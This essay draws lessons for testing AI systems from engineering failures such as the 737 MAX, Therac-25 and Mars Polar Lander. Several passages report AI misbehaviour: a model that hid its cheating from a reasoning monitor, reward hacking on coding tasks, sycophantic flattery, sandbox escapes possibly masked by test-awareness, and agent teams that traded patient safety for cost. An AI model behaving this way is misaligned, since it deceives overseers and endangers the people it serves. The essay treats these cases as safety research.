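A test of the assembled lander came close to exposing the mistake. On 4 June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. The software registered no touchdown, even when they pushed up on the footpads, because the sensors had been wired wrongly, following an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software registered a touchdown. But nobody unfolded the legs again. The first unfolding could not have revealed a false signal, because no signal was getting through. JPL thinks a second unfolding might have revealed the problem.

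Other checks also missed the fault. The software correctly ignored a simulated sensor that was stuck on, but engineers did not try a signal that came and went. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail, but the contractor's account of the software and its testing satisfied them. The fault, which took one extra line of code to fix, came to light when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines cut out.

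NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) advises engineers to repeat a test after correcting it, or after changing the hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to. An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way as the leg test. If a broken connection stops a model from sending email, the model will pass any test of whether it sends emails it shouldn't. That pass is not evidence of how the model will behave once the developer has repaired the connection.

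JPL judged that replacing tests with analysis had been an effective way to save money, though the project sometimes relied on models that nobody had thoroughly checked. A full test can also destroy the thing tested. The two small Deep Space 2 probes, which travelled with the lander, were meant to strike Mars at about 200 metres per second. Their engineers cancelled a planned crash test of a complete, powered probe, partly to keep to the schedule and partly because they had a better use for the hardware. Both probes were lost, and JPL could not identify a probable cause.

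### The alarms missing from Boeing's simulator

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and an automatic function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing assessed MCAS. Boeing added this function because the MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail. It acted on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but if the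 reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). Pilots tried the revised function in a simulator, and Boeing kept the function's hazard rating at "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

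Boeing simulated an MCAS malfunction by moving the tail as MCAS would. Pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the nose drop and a wheel turn beside them. Boeing wanted to know how they would react whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the false sensor reading. On both accident flights, a false reading triggered MCAS. It also set off both alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out amid these warnings that the tail was the urgent problem.

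Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the malfunction and follow the procedure for a runaway tail. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed reaction time as three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not looked at what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

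Boeing's assumption had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, eventually used the cutout switches to turn off electric control of the tail, and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the tail was already forcing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Electric control appears from the flight data to have been back on shortly before the crash. The NTSB found that the three crews had reacted in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

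Indonesia's investigators also blamed Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. According to World of Aviation, they found that a repair had left the replacement sensor wrongly calibrated, and that the manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing had pointed regulators to the system's success in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. The same kind of inference, from an older vehicle to a new one, had failed on Ariane 5.

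A better test would have fed the simulator a false sensor reading and let all the effects follow, but Boeing simulated only the one effect it had in mind. The NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond correctly. Designing the function to compare the two sensors could also have helped. They disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, which would have been a good reason to keep the function from activating.

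### Starliner's mission in segments

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew on a test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule had taken the wrong time from its rocket before lift-off, so its clock was 11 hours out. After separating from the rocket, it failed to fire its engines when it should have and used too much fuel, so it could not reach the station.

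Boeing had tested the mission's software in segments, partly because a single simulation from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, told reporters in February 2020 that a joint test with the rocket had stopped before the engine firing that went wrong, and that running it a little longer would have revealed the error. Short segments let engineers repeat the difficult parts many times, but each segment starts from conditions that the engineers set, so the tests can miss an error carried over from the previous segment.

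### How STPA looks for unsafe combinations

Engineers can look for dangerous interactions before they test anything. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in a 2018 handbook, has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback they receive.
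3. Take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

MCAS makes a simple example. The controller is the MCAS software, its command is to move the tail so that the nose goes down, and its feedback is the angle of attack. The third stage gives:

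| How the command could be unsafe | What it would mean on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The nose keeps rising when it is already too high |
| Harmful when given | The nose goes down in normal flight |
| Badly timed | MCAS pushes the nose down again just after the pilots have raised it |
| Applied for too long | The tail moves so far that the pilots struggle to hold the nose up |

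In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. One bad sensor is enough, because MCAS takes the angle from only one sensor at a time. The pilots also control the tail, so the analyst asks how the same bad sensor would affect them. It would shake the column and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, without showing the pilots which problem to deal with first. Engineers can then test this situation, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

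Such a table is much easier to fill in after two crashes than before them. The method makes people ask about every command, including those that have never gone wrong, but it cannot reveal a sensor or a person they left out of the diagram. It need not take much staff time. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. If they had done the analysis at the start, finding those defects would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents.

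*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites that trial as evidence and applies STPA to a company using an AI agent in its own research without knowing how far to trust it. The control structure includes the company's staff, monitoring programs and human reviewers as well as the model. Some possible causes of harm are technical, such as a safeguard that fails without anyone checking whether it worked. Others are organisational, such as security staff who detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the agent while managers want the work finished. A benchmark score for the model could not reveal that lack of authority.

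Mylius offers this as a demonstration, traces only four unsafe commands to their causes, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same things. The paper does not compare the results with those of a second team working without STPA, so it is better evidence that STPA can be used on AI than that STPA works better than the alternatives.

### From the model to the product

An AI model is one part of a product. A customer-service assistant, for example, combines a model with written instructions from the company, filters on what goes in and out, access to customer records, and staff who take over difficult cases. A medical model might put its warnings at the end of each answer, and an app might shorten those answers to fit a phone screen. The model would pass its tests for giving warnings and the app would pass its tests for length, but patients would never see the warnings.

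Testing the model alone is still worthwhile. If it gives dangerous advice by itself, it will probably do so in the product unless something stops it, and testing it alone shows the developer that the fault is in the model. But many companies build products on models made by others, and the model's system card cannot cover filters and staff that its maker has never seen. Someone has to test the model, filters and staff together, and repeat the tests when a new version of the model arrives.

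The staff need testing too. If a company relies on an employee to stop an agent when an alarm goes off, testing the alarm and the stop button separately doesn't measure how long the employee takes to understand the alarm and decide to act. The company could stage an incident at night, without warning, and measure how long the agent keeps working. To avoid Boeing's mistake, it should cause the underlying fault in a safe copy of the system instead of just sounding the alarm, so that the employee also receives the other messages the fault would produce.

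### Why teams of AI agents acted less safely

Developers also combine agents into teams, with each doing part of a job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tried each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000, but it could not do both:

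- Catching 95 per cent of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients. Even without a single unnecessary treatment, the bill is 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.
- An average of $1,000 pays for at most 14 treatments, so at least half the patients with sepsis would go untreated.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the standard team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 points for the remaining two.

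On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's ability, or from how well the team did on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's. Coders tended to stick to their own parts of the program. Teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it when they did notice. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites everyone else's work can do damage, but nobody in these teams was assigned to make the whole program safe.

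The researchers then changed the arrangement. The table shows the average improvement over the standard team in the share of sepsis cases caught. It also shows how much of that improvement the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement (percentage points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
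| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have made the coders decide more cautiously but not check more. The combination was the most reliable, though on the news task it only partly closed the gap for one model. The group chat's average gain could have been due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either.

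The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Another AI model judged the agents' actions from the transcripts, already knowing how each program had performed, which may have biased its judgements. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained the gap for only one model. But naming a safety lead, which was an experimental change, improved both the checking and the results on the sepsis task. This is good evidence that responsibility mattered there.

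The safety score also does not account for cost. A program that treated every patient would catch every case, at four times the permitted cost, so the study shows that teams put more weight on saving money, not that they are worse at the job. The study covers only Claude models. About 30 runs are enough to reveal a gap of 35 points, but if a team had no failures in 30 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as one in ten, by the rule of three. The teams also worked without human supervisors, so a company that plans to have people oversee its agents would need to include them in its own tests.

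## Ask what repeated fixing has removed

When tests of an assembled system reveal faults, its builders repair them and test again. Repeating this usually makes the system more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The improvement depends on how often the repaired faults would have caused trouble, and on whether each repair removed a cause or only the symptom that people had noticed.

### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

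The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could severely burn the patient.

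Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

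| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, perhaps twice | Said the suspected malfunction was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a switch and redesigned the switch system |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
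| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Confirmed a software fault and had hospitals disable a key |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Found a different software fault |

Both Tyler patients and the second Yakima patient died from their overdoses or from complications.

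AECL had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that could already work without one. Those models kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and used software for many of the interlocks' functions. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also reused parts of the Therac-20 program.

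AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without giving a reason. A manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, by the rule of three the failure rate could still have been as high as one every 900 hours.

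### A safety claim based on the wrong fault

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton accident. It suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, and changed the system so that the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

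A factor like that applies only to the risk from the repaired component. If switches had accounted for a tenth of the risk, making them perfect would have reduced the total by a tenth. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and if it did, the repair left the cause in place.

The number also made the next accident harder to recognise. The clinic in Yakima had its machine modified in September 1985, and in December a patient there developed a striped burn. Leveson and Turner quote the clinic's physicist, who wrote that after such an improvement in safety the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

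The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Stoppages were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to continue. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the malfunction, and said that it could not overdose a patient. Four days after the machine returned to service, the same thing happened to another patient.

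The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and they found that it depended on typing speed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for changes to the prescription only early in that time. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program could move the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings. The operator had become faster with practice, so two years of earlier treatments were weak evidence about whether this fault existed.

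AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open, and began to repair the software. The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault. According to Leveson and Turner, the program added one to a counter on each pass through its final checks, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the position check. The operator apparently gave the "set" command at that moment. If the fault depended only on the counter, a test of 100 attempts at random moments would miss it about two times in three.

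Both faults were easy to repair once understood, but repairing the first did not fix the second. The Tyler fault was older than the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner describe a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago that blew its fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, then worked properly for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the trouble to the same software fault, which the students set off by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. Nobody had been hurt because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. The software's good safety record depended partly on these interlocks, which AECL left out of the Therac-25.

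### Why the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to find

Engineers call the fall in failure rate as people find and repair faults "reliability growth". They can fit a curve to the early repairs and use it to predict the reliability that later ones will bring. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had measured its failure probability after each repair:

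| Faults repaired | Chance of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 |
| 2 | 0.1068 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.0008 |

After one repair the program failed on nearly every input, and after six it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities. If p is the chance per input of meeting the nth fault, the line is

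ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n.

On this trend, each fault is about four times as rare as the one before and takes about four times as long to find. At ten inputs a second, their target of a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight allows the program to fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15 of its inputs. The line falls below that level at the 24th fault, so engineers would first have to find and repair 23. If each test takes a tenth of a second, as in real use, the expected waits are:

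| Fault | Chance of meeting it per input | Expected time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | 6.3 × 10^-5 | 26 minutes |
| 10th | 9.1 × 10^-7 | 31 hours |
| 15th | 7.7 × 10^-10 | 4 years |
| 20th | 6.5 × 10^-13 | 4,900 years |
| 23rd | 9.4 × 10^-15 | 340,000 years |

Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce the wait for the last fault to 340 years. Butler and Finelli got similar results for the experiment's other five programs, with waits between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last fault.

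The fitted line also favours the program. On that line, every repair cuts the failure rate by about 76 per cent, but the last three repairs in the data cut it by 19, 44 and 35 per cent. The six measurements don't show that the trend would continue to the 23rd fault.

The early part of the same curve is the best argument for testing and repair. A team that needs a program to fail less than once in a million inputs could expect to reach that rate in a few days. That is reliable enough for a lot of software, and no other method is likely to be as cheap. The waits become absurdly long only because the target is so demanding.

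### How rarely most faults appear

Edward Adams of IBM studied faults that customers had reported in nine of the company's large software products, and published the results in 1984. He estimated how long one customer would have to run a product, on average, before each fault caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his data in eight groups, combined here into four:

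| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 16 or 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.6 or 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

IBM had so many customers that it could learn about a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on a single copy. With 10,000 copies running, such a fault causes about two failures a year. The nine products had very similar distributions, although they did very different jobs.

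Removing the 1.4 per cent of these faults that caused failures most often would have prevented more than half the failures, while removing the 61.6 per cent that caused them least often would have prevented about one in 35. A company that reports 1,000 repairs could have fixed mostly faults of either kind, so an assessor needs to know how often each fault was causing failures.

The number of faults found before release is a poor guide too. *Software Metrics Programs* describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80 per cent of the faults found before release were in modules that had none after release. Testers may find many faults in a module because it is bad or because they tested it well, and they may find none because they hardly tested it.

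Repairs can also make a program less reliable. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from faults that programmers had introduced while fixing something else. Suppose a repair removes a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years, but has a 5 per cent chance of adding a fault that causes one every 50 years. On average, the repair would prevent one failure every 5,000 years and cause one every 1,000 years, so it would be better to leave the program alone.

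A fault that appears once in 5,000 years hardly matters in an office program. It matters more when a single failure could kill someone, or when a program has many such faults. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* points out that individually rare errors can together cause failures at a significant rate. If a program had 10,000 faults this rare, a single user would meet one about every six months, and repairing any one of them would make no noticeable difference.

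### Faults that nobody sees

Adams could count only faults that someone had reported. Wentworth's (2022) essay on AI safety, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is about the faults nobody reports. He accepts that building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for AI, he argues, people will probably survive the arrival of very capable systems, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should concentrate on ways the cycle could fail. His readers already knew of two: a sudden jump in ability that leaves no second chance, and a model that behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth thinks several less dramatic ones are more likely.

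One is that people hide problems. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the program from sending the messages, and customers have the same trouble as before. Problems can also be hidden unintentionally. On the Therac-25, the overdoses overloaded the radiation sensors, which then gave low readings, so the Tyler operator saw an underdose on her screen and continued.

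People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator to run at home. The generator works as requested, and nobody thinks to ask whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Further tests of its power output would not prompt anyone to ask. The user could ask an AI which questions to ask, but would need enough knowledge to judge the answers. If one AI adviser warned a medieval lord that a strange powder would explode and another denied it, he could not easily tell which was right.

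Repeated testing and fixing can also miss harm that appears slowly. Engineers could see in a laboratory that adding lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. The damage to people was much less obvious and took a long time to appear. Wentworth argues that a test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal it, and that the worldwide use of leaded petrol was in effect that test.

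Lead was already known to be poisonous when it was first added to petrol. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes could slowly harm the public. People could have acted on that evidence without waiting for the results of mass exposure. Trial and correction did eventually lead governments to ban leaded petrol for cars, but the bans could not undo the harm to people who had already breathed the lead.

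Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here. He replies that it was hard to destroy humanity with twentieth-century technology. That is a fair reply about how much harm a hidden fault could do, but it doesn't establish how often AI development hides faults, which requires evidence.

### Does training on approval hide faults?

Wentworth mainly criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they rate highly. Raters consistently miss some mistakes, so Wentworth argues that training will favour answers whose faults the raters miss, even if the model is too simple to deceive anyone on purpose.

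There is a mild version of this claim and a strong one. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 faults, of which raters would notice 80:

- In the mild version, training removes 76 of the 80 noticeable faults and leaves the 20 hidden ones alone. The visible count falls by 95 per cent and the true count by 76 per cent, from 100 to 24. The model is much better, but 20 of its 24 remaining faults are hidden.
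- In the strong version, 30 of those 76 faults have only changed into forms that raters miss. The visible count still falls by 95 per cent, but 54 faults remain, 50 of them hidden.

The mild version is almost certainly true of any method that corrects only what people notice. The raters' scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as judgments from experts who have plenty of time or results on tasks with checkable answers.

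Evidence from 2025 supports the strong version in some conditions. Researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor, itself an AI model, found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Because the monitor was not human, the result suggests that the danger comes from training on any imperfect judge, and that Wentworth is wrong to single out human approval. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks behaved well in ordinary chats after RLHF, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

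Other evidence from that year shows that the cycle can recover after missing a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had given more weight to users' approval. OpenAI's standard tests had not caught the fault, but users noticed it within days and the company withdrew the update. The Anthropic researchers also found that more varied training, among other measures, greatly reduced the misbehaviour that ordinary chat training had not removed.

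The fall in sandbox escapes by Anthropic's Mythos models could mean that the fault was removed or only hidden, because the latest version also expressed more suspicion of being tested. Training against a known fault often works, but sometimes it hides the fault from whatever the developer used to detect it. The evidence does not show how often this happens, and studies can count only the hidden faults that somebody eventually found.

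### Repairs that remove a whole class of fault

A good repair can prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. The FDA wanted AECL to do more than correct the two known faults. The final plan for the Therac-25 added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength, whatever the software was doing. It also added an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985. AECL also fitted interlocks for two other functions. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that inspectors found no errors in the software for these functions but could not be confident in it, because the code was complicated and they had little time.

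These changes did not depend on finding every fault. According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA's Ed Miller could not be certain that all the dangerous software faults were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. AECL's quality manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if they had been installed in time. AECL planned those changes before anyone knew about the Yakima fault.

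Programmers can also rule out classes of fault. A language that prevents two processes from changing the same data at once removes one kind of race condition, even where it would rarely have appeared. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. The British firm Praxis, which used mathematical methods, had recorded one defect per 25,000 lines on a smart-card project. Ladkin says such methods demonstrably remove whole classes of error but cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates.

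Cobb and Mills promote a related approach called Cleanroom, in which programmers argue logically that their code is correct and a separate team runs it. They report that an IBM typewriter, whose 63,000 lines of code were written with some of these techniques, had millions of users over more than six years without a reported software failure. That is a remarkable record for a program of that size, although Cobb and Mills were advocates of the method and chose their examples, and users may not report every failure of a typewriter.

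*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a proposal from NVIDIA researchers, recommends that AI developers repair related failures together. After placing a failure in the "test space", the paper's map of conditions, the developer looks for a weakness shared by the whole region around it and retrains the model on that region instead of on the single case. For example, a self-driving car that hits a parked fire engine might have trouble with every emergency or public-service vehicle that stops in traffic.

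The paper compares the two approaches mathematically. Suppose M situations make the system fail, and one situation, chosen at random, comes up in each round of use. When s faults remain, the chance of meeting one is s/M. If a repair works with probability p, the expected wait for the next successful repair is M/(s × p) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M).

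If the situations fall into K equal groups, and a successful repair fixes a whole group, K replaces M in the formula. When M is 1,000 and repairs work half the time, fixing the faults one by one takes about 15,000 rounds. The last ten faults take up 39 per cent of those rounds because they so rarely come up. With 100 groups of ten, and group repairs that work only a quarter of the time, the total is about 2,100 rounds.

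This advantage depends on the assumption that a group repair also fixes situations nobody has encountered yet. That is often reasonable for a hardware interlock, but the developer of a trained model needs to check it, since the model may learn about fire engines and school buses without learning the general rule. The researchers have not built the complete system. They accept that an urgent failure needs an immediate patch and that grouping won't help where failures have little in common.

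Their main example is weaker than the mathematics. They describe a fatal crash into a fire engine in 2023 and a failure to stop properly near a school bus in 2025, and infer that the developer had patched only the first problem. But their evidence for the patch is that they knew of no later reports of crashes into fire engines. According to the news stories they cite, the two incidents also involved different Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and the school bus failure occurred in a demonstration with child-sized dummies.

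AI agents might make testing and repair much faster where someone has already defined a failure and found a way to measure it, because they could try many repairs and compare the results. They would help less with the failures that worry Wentworth, which nobody has yet found a way to measure.

### Telling a cured cause from a suppressed symptom

An assessor can first ask whether the developers could produce the failure at will before the repair, and whether it stopped when they made the repair and returned when they undid it. AECL never reproduced the Hamilton accident, so it could not tell whether the new switch system had fixed anything. At Tyler, Hager could produce the malfunction at will, which made it possible to test the repair properly.

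An AI model's failure may have no single trigger, so the developer has to compare failure rates before and after the repair. The comparison is most informative when it uses a measure that played no part in the repair. If the model was trained against one monitor, has anyone checked it with a different one, or had experts examine its work without using a monitor? Did the failure also become rarer in other languages, in longer tasks and with new tools? If a little further training on an unrelated subject brings the behaviour back, the first repair probably only suppressed it.

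It also helps to ask what would happen if the repair failed. On the Therac-20, the result was a blown fuse. Training a model not to send emails without permission makes unauthorized emails less likely, while removing its access to email prevents them. If the model needs that access, the company can require a person to approve each message, but it then has to check that people read the messages before approving them.

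The last thing to examine is how the developer handles complaints it can't explain. Soon after the first accident, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire its electron beam without spreading it. Engineers told him three days later that it could not, and nobody investigated further. The hospital physicist in Tyler recalled that after the first accident there, AECL said it knew of no other overdoses, although it had modified the machines because of the one in Hamilton.

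## Watch the system in use and release it in stages

Hospitals that used the Therac-25 had trouble learning about overdoses elsewhere because AECL did not tell them. In commercial aviation, by contrast, investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings, and regulators can order every airline with the same aircraft to repair it. The resulting safety record is the strongest evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safe by using it, watching how it fails and fixing it.

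### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

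The risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, or by half every decade. It was 39 times lower in the last period than in the first, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

No manufacturer could have demonstrated such a rate before carrying passengers. By the rule of three, that would take about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, or about five months of flights by all the world's airlines. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that rigorous analysis is vital but reaches its limits well short of the reliability that jetliners need. On this view, much of that reliability had to come from experience in service.

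Disasters such as those of the Comet, Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 cannot show how often testing is enough, because inquiries cover only the systems that failed. Aviation also has figures that include the safe flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which leaves out Soviet, Russian and Chinese-built jets, counts 998 million departures since 1959 and 2,219 accidents, or about one for every 450,000 departures. But the industry learned from accidents that killed 31,716 people.

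Some of the improvement came from equipment aimed at a known cause of accidents. Crews of early jets sometimes flew a sound aircraft into a hillside they could not see. Later jets had better navigation displays and a device that warns of rising ground. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), their rate of such accidents was 87 per cent lower than the previous generation's. The newest generation has computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle, and its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower than the generation before it. Airbus builds most of these newest aircraft. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of their design, because they have flown in years with better training and regulation.

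### What the aviation record depends on

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The US regulator soon required ground-warning equipment on large airliners, and in 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from crews at every airline.

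The industry can learn this way because it survives its accidents. A crash may kill several hundred people, but thousands of similar aircraft remain, and engineers can repair them. Most accidents also kill nobody (275 of the 306 that Boeing counts in 2016–2025), and investigators can learn from those too.

Investigators also need evidence and independence. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. International rules make the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, and many countries give this job to a separate body, such as the NTSB, which neither builds nor regulates aircraft. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the rules require. Regional rates ranged from 81 per cent in the former Soviet states to 19 per cent in Africa.

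Finally, someone needs the authority to impose a remedy. Aviation regulators can set a deadline for a repair or ground a whole fleet, and they kept the 737 MAX out of service for well over a year.

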